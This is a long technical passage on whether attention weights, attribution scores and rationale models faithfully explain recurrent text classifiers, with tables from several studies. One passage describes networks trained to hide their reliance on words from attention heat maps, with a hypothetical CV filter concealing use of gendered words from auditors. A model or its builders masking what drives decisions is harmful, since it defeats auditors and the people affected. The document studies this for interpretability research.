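Attention weights look like an explanation because there is one per word, none is negative and they add up to 1. The network also uses them, unlike LIME's scores. If "waste" gets a weight of 0.6 in "what a waste of time", a reader will probably conclude that the word accounts for 60% of the decision.

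An attention weight has no sign and belongs to no particular class. The logit for class $c$ is a sum with one term per position, $\alpha_t (w_c \cdot h_t)$, and the weight $\alpha_t$ is only one factor in each term. A word with a weight of 0.5 and $w_c \cdot h_t = 0.1$ adds 0.05 to the logit, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and $w_c \cdot h_t = -3$ subtracts 0.6. The second word has twelve times the effect, but a heat map of the weights would show it in a paler colour. Displaying the products instead of the weights would solve this problem with almost no extra computation.

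A deeper problem would remain, because each state already contains information about other words. In "not good", the forward state at "good" can reflect "not", and the backward state at "not" can reflect "good". Suppose a bidirectional version of the toy classifier stores the phrase's full score of −1 at both positions. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give the same prediction, −1, as weights of 0.1 and 0.9, although one heat map highlights "not" and the other highlights "good".

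### Do the weights agree with other scores?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this happens in trained networks. They reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

They compared attention with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, using Kendall's tau. This measure compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if they put every pair of words in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The table shows the average for each of the two classes:

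| Texts | LSTM: attention and gradients | LSTM: attention and removal | Order-free encoder: attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Full film reviews | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Hockey and baseball posts | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Clinical notes, diabetes | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| Clinical notes, type of anaemia | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.81, 0.81 |

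On the film-review sentences, attention and gradients agreed on about 70% of word pairs. With the order-free encoder, which processes each word separately, they agreed on about 85%. The difference supports Jain and Wallace's explanation that the LSTM mixes the words before the attention layer weights them.

Gradients aren't a ground truth for word importance either, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge. They also held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients omit any effect a word has by changing those weights. But the removal scores include that effect and led to the same conclusion. On nearly all the tasks, gradient and removal scores also agreed with each other considerably more than either did with attention.

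Tau is a poor measure for long texts because it counts every pair of words equally. A clinical note of 1,858 words, the average for the diabetes task, has about 1.7 million pairs, and only 0.5% of them include any of the five most important words. Ranking those five terribly instead of perfectly would change tau by only about 0.01. The coefficients for the short film-review sentences, which average 19 words, are therefore better evidence than those for the notes.

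### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept each text's hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They first shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the change was small, even when one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals. Simplified to one alternative per text, with two classes, the problem is:

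$$\max_{\alpha'} \; \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha', \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\alpha') - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. The search often found alternative weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" while the alternative highlighted "was", and both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive.

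An end user who sees only the first heat map gets a sensible reason for the label, but the same hidden states would have produced the same label with attention weights that suggest a nonsensical one. Jain and Wallace conclude that we cannot say the network made its prediction because it attended to "waste".

### Removing what attention marks as important

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention, which ignored the link between states and words and checked only whether the weights rank the states correctly. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and reran the output layer. Their networks sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

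In recurrent networks with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts. Removing that sentence usually had more effect than removing a random one, so the weights gave some indication of importance. Some texts may also have repeated the same evidence in several sentences, which would hide the importance of each one, as it does with occlusion.

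The stronger evidence against attention comes from removing several items in order of importance until the decision changes, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Serrano and Smith compared the attention ranking with one based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Redundant evidence can't explain this difference, because both rankings were tested on the same texts.

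Networks with a recurrent encoder and attention over single words often changed their decisions only after a large share of the text was removed. Networks that used only each word's near neighbours changed theirs after less was removed, and networks with no encoder after less still. In the networks with no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients, or better. Recurrent encoders apparently spread the evidence from a few words over many positions. Leaving out the recurrent encoder could make attention more informative, but in these experiments it lowered the accuracy of the word-level networks by 3 to 6 percentage points.

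### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the network computes the weights, so nobody can set them freely without breaking the model. Jain and Wallace found separate weights for each text, but no single network that would produce them all. With 179 weights in an average film review and only one output, many combinations will naturally give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide one explanation without it being the only possible one.

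"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) proposes four tests for deciding when attention is informative. One replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On two news tasks this made almost no difference to classification performance, and the paper comments that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test trains the same network from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary by chance. On film-review sentences, the weights were surprisingly stable.

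For the third test, they gave the LSTM's weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and reach 1 for a perfect classifier:

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Full film reviews | Review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
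| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Word-by-word, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Word-by-word, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Word-by-word, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. This is the best evidence that attention picks out words that matter for the task, but the LSTM may not have relied on those words in the same way, because its states at those positions contain much more than the words.

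The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole network to copy the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible:

$$\text{loss} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how much the two networks' predictions differ, the second measures how much their attention differs, and λ sets the balance. Networks with similar predictions but different attention do exist. On full film reviews, one reached an F1 score of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights. This divergence is less extreme than what Jain and Wallace found by treating each text separately. On three of the four tasks, the adversarial weights were also poor guides for the simple network.

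Even a successful adversary doesn't prove that the original weights were unfaithful, because it is a different network and may reach the same answers in a different way. Wiegreffe and Pinter still say the result should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation of a prediction. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, since both accept that attention often ranks words differently from gradients, and neither shows that a highlighted word caused the prediction.

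### Attention over clinical notes

Attention weights mattered most on the diabetes task, where the network predicts from a hospital discharge summary whether the patient received the diagnosis code for diabetes. Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the LSTM's F1 score by 0.07, the largest drop in the table. Jain and Wallace found that when the network predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and very different weights rarely gave the same result. They suspect that a few words are almost decisive for this diagnosis, so the prediction depends on giving them weight.

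For notes without the diagnosis, by contrast, very different weights left the prediction unchanged, and in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test the weights for this class varied considerably from one training run to the next. That makes sense, because the reason for predicting "no diabetes" is that something is missing, and no word in the note marks its absence. A coder therefore has more reason to trust the highlights on a suggested code than those on a note for which the classifier suggests nothing.

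Even a good highlight only shows the coder which line to read, as in the earlier example of "no pneumonia". Wiegreffe and Pinter mention an earlier network for assigning medical codes whose attention-based explanations people evaluated directly. Such judgments measure how plausible the explanations seem to people, not how faithfully they reflect the network's computation.

### Why not use attribution scores instead?

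Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the debate had overlooked the obvious alternatives of gradient methods, LRP and occlusion, which were designed to find the words most relevant to a prediction. These methods follow the whole computation from the word vectors to the output, whereas attention weights describe a single point in the middle of it. Attention takes slightly less computation because it needs no backward pass, but computing a gradient takes one line of code and very little time. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd to check attention against gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

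Attention weights can also hide what a network relies on. Bastings and Filippova cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained networks to put little attention on certain words while still demonstrably using them. A company could train a CV filter this way to hide its reliance on gendered words. An auditor who looked only at the attention weights would find nothing wrong, but removing the gendered words and running the filter again could reveal that it uses them.

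The argument is strongest for developers, who need faithful scores. Bastings and Filippova take developers to be the implied audience of the debate, but allow that attention may be useful for other people and purposes. They cite a study in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. But someone contesting a decision also needs faithful scores, as in the example of the removed post.

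### Training attention to be more faithful

If the problem is that hidden states mix the words, training could keep the states more distinct. Bastings and Filippova describe two methods from 2020 that do this. Mohankumar and colleagues noticed that an LSTM's states at different positions are very similar, and added a training objective that makes them more diverse. With this objective, removing highly weighted states changed decisions more easily than it did with ordinary attention. Tutek and Šnajder used an objective that ties each state more closely to the word at its position.

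Both methods address the cause that the toy example illustrates. Changing the attention weights has little effect on the output when the states at "not" and "good" are nearly the same, and more effect when they differ. But a state that stays close to its own word can capture less context, and capturing context is the reason for using a recurrent network.

Another approach trains the attention weights to match a better ranking of the words. *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) describes earlier methods that use attribution scores as the target, and criticizes most of them for giving all the important words the same weight. It derives its training signal from perturbed texts instead. This may improve the classifier, particularly on texts where a strong word such as "great" comes before a "but". As a way to explain predictions, the approach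 adds an unnecessary step, since the company could show the attribution scores directly.

### Selecting words before predicting

Rationale models replace soft attention weights with a yes-or-no choice for each word. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the original version. One recurrent network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of selection. A second network, the predictor, receives only the selected words. The selector learns from the training labels alone, with no annotations showing which words to select.

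If $z_t$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 otherwise, x is the text and y is the correct answer, the cost of a selection is

$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises every selected word, which keeps the rationale short. The third penalises every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours connected phrases. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁. In "The food was not good", the penalties then total 4λ₁ for selecting "not good" and 8λ₁ for selecting "food" and "good".

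For the two-word test case, suppose the predictor is the toy classifier, the correct answer is −1, λ₁ = 0.1 and λ₂ = 0.2. The objective value is 0.2 for selecting both words, 1.0 for neither, 1.3 for only "not" and 4.3 for only "good". The whole phrase has the lowest value, so it is the best rationale. Like Anchors, this method avoids dividing the −1 between the words, but it doesn't show the end user that "not" reversed the effect of "good".

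Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews, which rate appearance, smell and palate separately. The model predicted one rating at a time, and they checked whether the selected words came from sentences that people had marked as being about that aspect:

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
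| Rationale model | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The rationales contained 7% to 14% of the words, or roughly 10 to 20 words per review. In a separate test, the model predicted all the ratings together and was nearly as accurate as a network given the full reviews.

These figures measure plausibility, since they compare the selection with human judgments. They also depend on how the training reviews were chosen. Beers that smell good tend to look good too, so Lei and colleagues trained on reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Without that step, comments about smell would have been useful evidence for appearance, and selecting them would have been correct.

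The model shows only evidence for the answer it gives. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) proposes selecting a separate rationale for each class, which would let a customer see the evidence both for and against a complaint.

### Learning from yes-or-no choices

Ordinary training can't improve the selector directly, because a choice between 0 and 1 has no slope. Lei and colleagues use an identity that turns the slope of the average cost into something a program can estimate by sampling:

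$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(z)] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cost}(z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(z \mid x)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the selector's weights. The program draws a few selections, runs the predictor on each and makes those with higher loss less likely. The estimate is right on average but noisy. A 145-word review, the average length in the beer data, has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible selections, and the program tries only a few. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes this variance as a weakness of the method.

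Later models mostly use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) adopted to make training faster and more stable. It adds random noise $g_t$ to the selector's preference $a_t$ for keeping a word and computes a soft choice

$$s_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_t + g_t}{\kappa}\right)$$

Lowering the temperature κ pushes $s_t$ closer to 0 or 1. If $a_t + g_t$ is 0.5, a temperature of 5 gives $s_t = 0.52$, and a temperature of 0.1 gives $s_t = 0.99$. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) lower the temperature from 5 to 0.1 during training. Their program rounds $s_t$ to 0 or 1 before passing the word to the predictor, but uses the gradient of the unrounded value to update the selector.

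Neither technique removes what Dai and Goebel call the "chicken and egg" problem. The selector needs a good predictor to learn which words are useful, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. While both are bad, they can converge on selections that the predictor can use but that make no sense to a reader.

### A private code between selector and predictor

The selector reads the whole text, so it can infer the label before selecting anything. It could then select a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. A predictor trained alongside it would learn this code and classify the reviews correctly. The length penalty encourages the code, because the penalty is smaller for a single full stop than for a phrase such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Researchers call this failure degeneration.

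In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show a real example, which they say they cherry-picked. A model correctly predicted that a beer review was positive about appearance, but its whole rationale was a single period (".").

They trace the failure to chance correlations that training then strengthens. Nearly all reviews contain full stops, so a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Suppose an untrained selector happens to pick full stops from 60% of the positive reviews and 40% of the negative ones. If the two classes are equally common, 60% of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate full stops with the positive label, and the selector then gets a lower loss for picking them from positive reviews. The model can therefore create a misleading cue even when the data contains none.

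To show how easily a predictor learns from meaningless words, Liu and colleagues trained one on random selections of about 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same snippets, so they contained little real sentiment. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had mostly memorised its snippets. The experiment shows how a code between selector and predictor might start, but not that one had formed.

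### Attempts to break the code

Most early remedies give the model some contact with the rest of the text. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several. 3PLAYER adds a second predictor that sees only the unselected words, so it can find the real evidence if the selector misses it and picks a full stop instead. A2R uses soft attention to pass information about the full text to the predictor. *FR* (2022) uses one encoder for both the selector and the predictor. Liu and colleagues credit FR with the strongest improvements among these methods, but note that such remedies can still fail.

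Their 2025 method adds an attacker, a third network that selects words from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. The predictor learns to give both labels equal probability when it receives the attacker's selection, so using the full stop as a code no longer helps.

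When a negative review also contains real praise, the attacker can pick that praise, and the predictor then gets a target of 0.5 for a phrase that ought to count as positive. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited harm. If the phrase comes equally often from positive reviews, with a target of 1, and from the attacker, the average target is 0.75, which is still clearly positive. Praise is presumably more common in positive reviews, which would raise the average above 0.75.

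They tested the method with GRUs that selected about 10% of each text. Overlap is the F1 score between the selected words and those that people marked:

| Aspect | Accuracy: standard, with attacker | Overlap: standard, with attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 79.7%, 82.8% | 48.8%, 57.8% |
| Beer, aroma | 82.9%, 86.3% | 63.7%, 66.6% |
| Beer, palate | 84.7%, 86.6% | 58.7%, 62.0% |
| Hotel, location | 97.5%, 97.5% | 47.1%, 51.7% |
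| Hotel, service | 97.5%, 97.0% | 33.5%, 47.1% |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96.0%, 96.5% | 31.6%, 36.4% |

A company can't rely on accuracy to detect this problem. In the hotel experiments, the standard model classified 97.5% of the reviews correctly for service, although its rationales had little in common with what people marked. The attacker increased the overlap in every row of the results table, but in most cases it was still only about half of a perfect match. Liu and colleagues also ran each text experiment with only one random seed.

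They also found that attacks on standard models had a very high success rate, which fell to around 50%, close to chance, with the extra training. The high rate suggests that the standard predictors had learned meaningless cues, though mixed reviews would also have given the attacker real phrases to use. A developer can run the same attack on any rationale model before releasing it and read the words that fool it.

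*Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) questions the training objective. Standard models are trained to select the text that shares the most information with the label, but a private code also shares a lot of information with it. The paper instead proposes examining how much the network uses the input it receives.

Another option is to train the two networks separately. According to Liu and colleagues, *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* does this by selecting words whose importance scores pass a threshold. Training then doesn't reward the selector for encoding the label in its choice of words. But the quality of the rationale still depends on the attribution method that produces the scores.

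Dai and Goebel address the weakness of small models. They first train a large rationale model, the teacher, and then train a smaller one to imitate both its selections and its predictions. They use transformers, but the method works with other types of network. In one example, a small model misclassified a film review because it selected criticism of a television adaptation. After learning from the teacher, it classified the review correctly. The method significantly improved the small models' accuracy, but it doesn't address the problem of private codes, since a teacher that had one would presumably pass it on.

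### What the selection guarantees

In a rationale model, only the selected words reach the predictor. Dai and Goebel replace the embeddings of all other words with zero vectors, so none of the information in those embeddings reaches the predictor. An attention layer does not block information this way, because even a word with a weight of zero can affect the states at other positions.

Liu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion" and describe it as a guarantee that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. The guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the whole classifier. In the full-stop example, the words "not good" may lead the selector to pick a comma, which then produces the negative label, so the decisive words never appear in the rationale. When zero vectors keep the selected words in their original positions, the predictor could even learn a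 code based on those positions.

The design also does not show why the selector chose these words. The selector is usually a recurrent network itself, so explaining its choices requires the methods described in the earlier sections.

The guarantee can still help someone contest a decision. Suppose a rationale model removes the earlier scam warning, which begins "Never send money", and gives "guaranteed returns" as its rationale. The post's writer then knows that the predictor did not receive the word "Never", and can argue that the classifier judged the warning by only two of its words. But the rationale doesn't show whether a different opening would have kept the post up, since the new wording might have changed what the selector picked. Someone has to run the classifier on the reworded post to find out.

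## How faithful the scores are to the network

The methods in the previous sections give "not good" seven different pairs of scores, although they all explain the same small formula:

| Method | "not" | "good" | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | 4 | 1 | Sensitivity to each word, without direction |
| Gradient times input | −2 | −1 | Slope at the full text, times the input |
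| Occlusion | −2 | −1 | Change from removing one word |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 0 | Share of the change from an empty text, along a straight path |
| Shapley values | −1 | 0 | Average effect of adding the word, over all orders |
| LIMSSE | −0.8 | 0.2 | Weight in a linear model of short substrings |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 0 | −1 | Credit when gates count as fixed weights |
| LRP, equal shares | −1 | −0.5 | Credit when gates get half |
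| REAT, reading forward | 0 | −1 | What the running score gained at the word |
| Contextual decomposition | 0 | 1 | The word's score without help from the others |

The scores differ because they answer different questions, not because any were miscalculated. A customer who wants to know what to change needs the occlusion scores, while a developer who wants to know whether the network treats "good" as positive needs contextual decomposition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces these differences to a few choices, including what it means for a word to be absent and which neutral text serves as the comparison. It argues that a disagreement between two methods tells us about the model only to the extent that the methods share those choices. Designing a faithfulness test involves similar choices, so its result depends partly on which question the test is closest to.

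### Sums with known answers

Arras and colleagues avoided the problem with an arithmetic task for which they knew the correct scores. The network reads a sequence of numbers, two of which matter, and has to output either their sum or the first minus the second. For each version they trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit. They then explained the outputs for 2,500 new sequences of 13 or 14 steps. All the relevance should go to the two numbers that matter:

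| Method | Addition: share on the right positions | Subtraction: share on the right positions |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9% | 49.4% |
| LRP, equal shares | 54.1% | 42.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| LRP, absolute-proportional | 18.0% | 15.1% |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1% | 15.0% |

On subtraction, the two proportional rules did no better than a method that spread its scores evenly, which would put about 15% on the right positions. Occlusion wasn't much better. The results of contextual decomposition varied widely from one LSTM to the next, and its scores for the first number tended to fall when that number rose.

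Unlike addition, subtraction requires the network to track which number came first. Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion fails because every training input contained two relevant numbers, so the network's output isn't meaningful when one is missing. They suspect that contextual decomposition fails because saturated gates make its approximation inaccurate.

They call the task a necessary but not sufficient test. Correct scores exist only because the output is a plain sum with one term per number. Gradient times input is exact for such functions, so the task suits it. The task does not show how to divide a joint effect like the one in "not good".

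### Deleting words from reviews

For real text, Arras and colleagues used a deletion test on 1,849 film-review sentences of at least ten words. They scored the words for the correct class and deleted up to three per sentence. Where the network had been right, they began with the words that most supported the correct class, and accuracy should fall. Where it had been wrong, they began with the words that most opposed that class, and accuracy should rise. On their scale, random deletion is 0 and occlusion based on probabilities is 100:

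| Method | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, probabilities | 100 | 100 |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion, logits | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, absolute-proportional | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal shares | −3 | 3 |

Occlusion has an advantage because its scoring procedure is almost the same as the test itself. LRP's result is more impressive because it came so close to occlusion's with one forward and one backward pass.

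In the column for wrong predictions, which matters more to people who contest a decision, LRP achieved only half as much as occlusion on probabilities. This is probably not a weakness of LRP in particular, because occlusion on logits did no better than LRP. Unlike a probability, the logit for one class leaves out a word's effect on the competing classes.

Contextual decomposition and occlusion both did well on this test, although both had failed at subtraction. Sentiment networks mostly add up positive and negative words, so a method can pass without handling word order well.

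The results also depend on how a method treats gates. Poerner and colleagues describe a similar test by Ancona and colleagues on a sentiment LSTM. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients tied for first place, and LRP did worse, but that version of LRP passed relevance through the gates differently. Anyone buying an explanation tool "based on LRP" therefore needs to know which rule it uses for gates.

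Du and colleagues avoided deleting single words, because they found that removing an irrelevant word could also lower the probability a lot just by breaking the grammar. They took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell:

| Method | GRU | LSTM | Bidirectional GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
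| REAT | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.196 |
| Gradient times input | 0.301 | 0.199 | 0.178 |
| Gradient norm | 0.272 | 0.243 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.113 |
| LIME | 0.209 | 0.188 | 0.092 |

REAT came first on all three networks, but it led by only 0.01 on the GRU. Over 142 texts, that adds up to 1.4, so one or two texts could account for it. Its lead on the LSTM is more convincing. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, which is to delete each part in turn and pick the one whose deletion lowers the probability more. This would get the highest possible score by definition, with only two extra runs of the network.

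### Mixed documents and distant subjects

Poerner and colleagues designed two tests that don't delete anything. In one, they shuffled sentences from many documents, joined ten at a time and let the network classify the result. If it chose "electronics", the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence about electronics. In the other, a network predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural, and the highest-scoring word should be the subject. These are the results for LSTMs:

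| Method | Mixed Yelp reviews | Mixed newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, logits | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| DeepLIFT | 94% | 78% | 85% |
| LRP, signal-take-all | 91% | 79% | 86% |
| Cell decomposition | 92% | 77% | 86% |
| Integrated gradients | 85% | 60% | 78% |
| Gradient times input | 81% | 59% | 73% |
| Occlusion, one word | 74% | 60% | 86% |
| Gradient norm | 67% | 25% | 63% |
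| Random word | 70% | 22% | 27% |

LIMSSE was best or nearly best on the mixed documents but, as its six-word limit would suggest, failed to find subjects reliably. Always choosing the last word before the verb would have been right 66% of the time. LRP and DeepLIFT did well on both tests, with both the LSTM and the GRU. Cell decomposition matched them on the LSTM but did worse on the mixed documents with the GRU. Poerner and colleagues advise against it because it misses some of the routes information can take through the network.

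The high Yelp scores are less meaningful than they look, since a random word is right 70% of the time. The newsgroup column, with twenty classes, separates the methods much better.

Occlusion's results can depend heavily on how many words it hides at a time. Hiding seven instead of one raised its result on the Yelp reviews from 74% to 93%, but lowered it on the verb task from 86% to 63%.

All the methods became less dependable when the network predicted the wrong verb form. LRP's top word was a noun of the predicted number 91% of the time when the prediction was correct and 52% of the time when it was wrong. The network may have relied on something other than a noun when it was wrong, so the drop doesn't prove that LRP was unfaithful. But people mostly ask for explanations of decisions they think are wrong, and the test provides the least assurance for those.

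The answer key isn't perfect either. A positive review can contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue to a plural verb even though it isn't a noun. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the comparison between methods more than the percentages.

### Methods tested by their inventors

Much of this evidence comes from researchers with their own methods to promote. Poerner and colleagues invented LIMSSE, Du and colleagues invented REAT, and Arras and colleagues were testing the gate rule they had proposed in 2017. This is still common. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), for example, introduces an attribution method for language models and reports that the method was the most faithful on all three datasets tested, including film reviews.

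Inventors can get favorable results without cheating, because they know how to set up their method well and tend to choose a test that measures what it was built to capture. Results from other teams therefore deserve more weight. Signal-take-all LRP has the best record among these studies because Poerner and colleagues, who did not invent it, found that it performed well on both of their tests. REAT has no comparable support.

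LRP also did well on gene data. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) hid genes in order of relevance and found LRP more faithful than integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers). It used the same evaluation to choose among LRP's rules, which may have helped LRP. The models don't process text and aren't LSTMs, so the result only modestly strengthens the case for using LRP on a recurrent text classifier.

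### Predictions that survive on one word

Deletion tests assume that a network becomes less confident when the evidence is removed. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed that this assumption can be badly wrong. They repeatedly removed the least important word for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One network, asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" about a short passage, still answered correctly when the question was reduced to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

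This was typical. Questions about passages shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and sentences in an inference task to 1.5. People scored 32% on the shortened questions, compared with 81% on the originals. When asked to choose between these shortened texts and ones shortened by deleting words at random, they showed almost no preference.

A strange heat map can be faithful to the network. In a question about where the Broncos practised, "Broncos" ranked as the least important word, and the network gave the same answer without it, although the passage named two teams. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the network, not the scoring method. A low score for "Broncos" would correctly expose the network's fault.

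They also found that removing a single unimportant word from another question moved "advertisement" from the most important word in the heat map to the least important. A heat map therefore applies only to the exact text it was made for. If a customer rewrites a complaint after seeing the highlights, the new version needs a new explanation.

This happens partly because the network is never trained to be uncertain about fragments. Feng and colleagues trained their networks further to be uncertain about the shortened inputs. The shortest questions that kept the prediction grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and accuracy didn't fall. This extra training makes sufficient word sets more sensible as explanations, but it requires changing the network.

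### Retraining after each deletion

Another solution is to train a new network on the texts with words missing, so that it has seen such gaps in training. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the 10% of words with the highest scores in every text, retrained, scored the remaining words again, masked another 10%, and so on. They recomputed the scores each time because a text can contain the same evidence more than once. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a network can still classify the sentiment from "liked" after "great" is masked, even if the method correctly scored "great" as important.

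If p(r) is the performance after masking a share r of the words by importance, and b(r) the performance after masking them at random, their measure is in essence

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\, dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\, dr}$$

A method no better than random masking gets 0%. One that removes all the useful information straight away gets 100%. The table shows the averages over five training runs for bidirectional LSTMs with attention:

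| Task | Attention | Gradient norm | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 15.7% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Full film reviews | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Clinical notes, diabetes | 66.5% | 57.4% | 33.7% | 11.4% |
| Clinical notes, anaemia | 7.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| Inference between sentences | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |

No method is best on every dataset. Integrated gradients led on film reviews but did worse than random masking on sentence inference. Attention did better than the debate about it would suggest, especially on the diabetes notes, where the network also depends on attention most. The results also vary with the architecture. On sentence inference, integrated gradients scored 56.7% with the transformer RoBERTa and −13.9% with the LSTM.

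The negative values may arise because the masking can reveal a review's label. Suppose a method correctly finds that "bad" signals a negative review, so the program masks "bad" in the negative reviews but not in the positive ones. Any "bad" still visible then indicates a positive review, and the retrained network can learn to use that. Madsen and colleagues say this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

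The larger drawback is that the retrained networks are not the one that made the decision. The test can help a hospital choose a method for its kind of network and notes, but it can't confirm the explanation of a particular diagnosis code. Madsen and colleagues also tested only the four methods in the table, which don't include LRP, occlusion or phrase scores.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) removes the need to retrain by including masked texts in the original training. The model that people use is then already familiar with masked words, so anyone can test its explanations directly. The paper applies this to transformers, but developers could presumably train an LSTM on masked texts too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also requires, as part of its definition of faithfulness, that scores predict the effect of changing the input and that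 the changes be of a kind that appeared in training. By this definition, gradients are not faithful because they don't predict the effect of such changes, and ordinary occlusion is not faithful because its changes did not appear in training.

### Planting a shortcut

Developers can also plant a known answer in real text. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) adds words that give away the label, checks that the trained classifier uses them, and then measures whether each method ranks them near the top. This directly tests whether a tool would have found "Kolstad". Some versions of methods that earlier work had dismissed were better at finding the planted words than versions it had called superior.

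Madsen and colleagues consider this the most valid of the earlier approaches but say its scope is limited. A network may behave very differently on a text with a planted shortcut than on an ordinary one. A method that finds a single decisive word may still fail on a review whose verdict depends on how several clauses combine.

### Three criteria applied to "not good"

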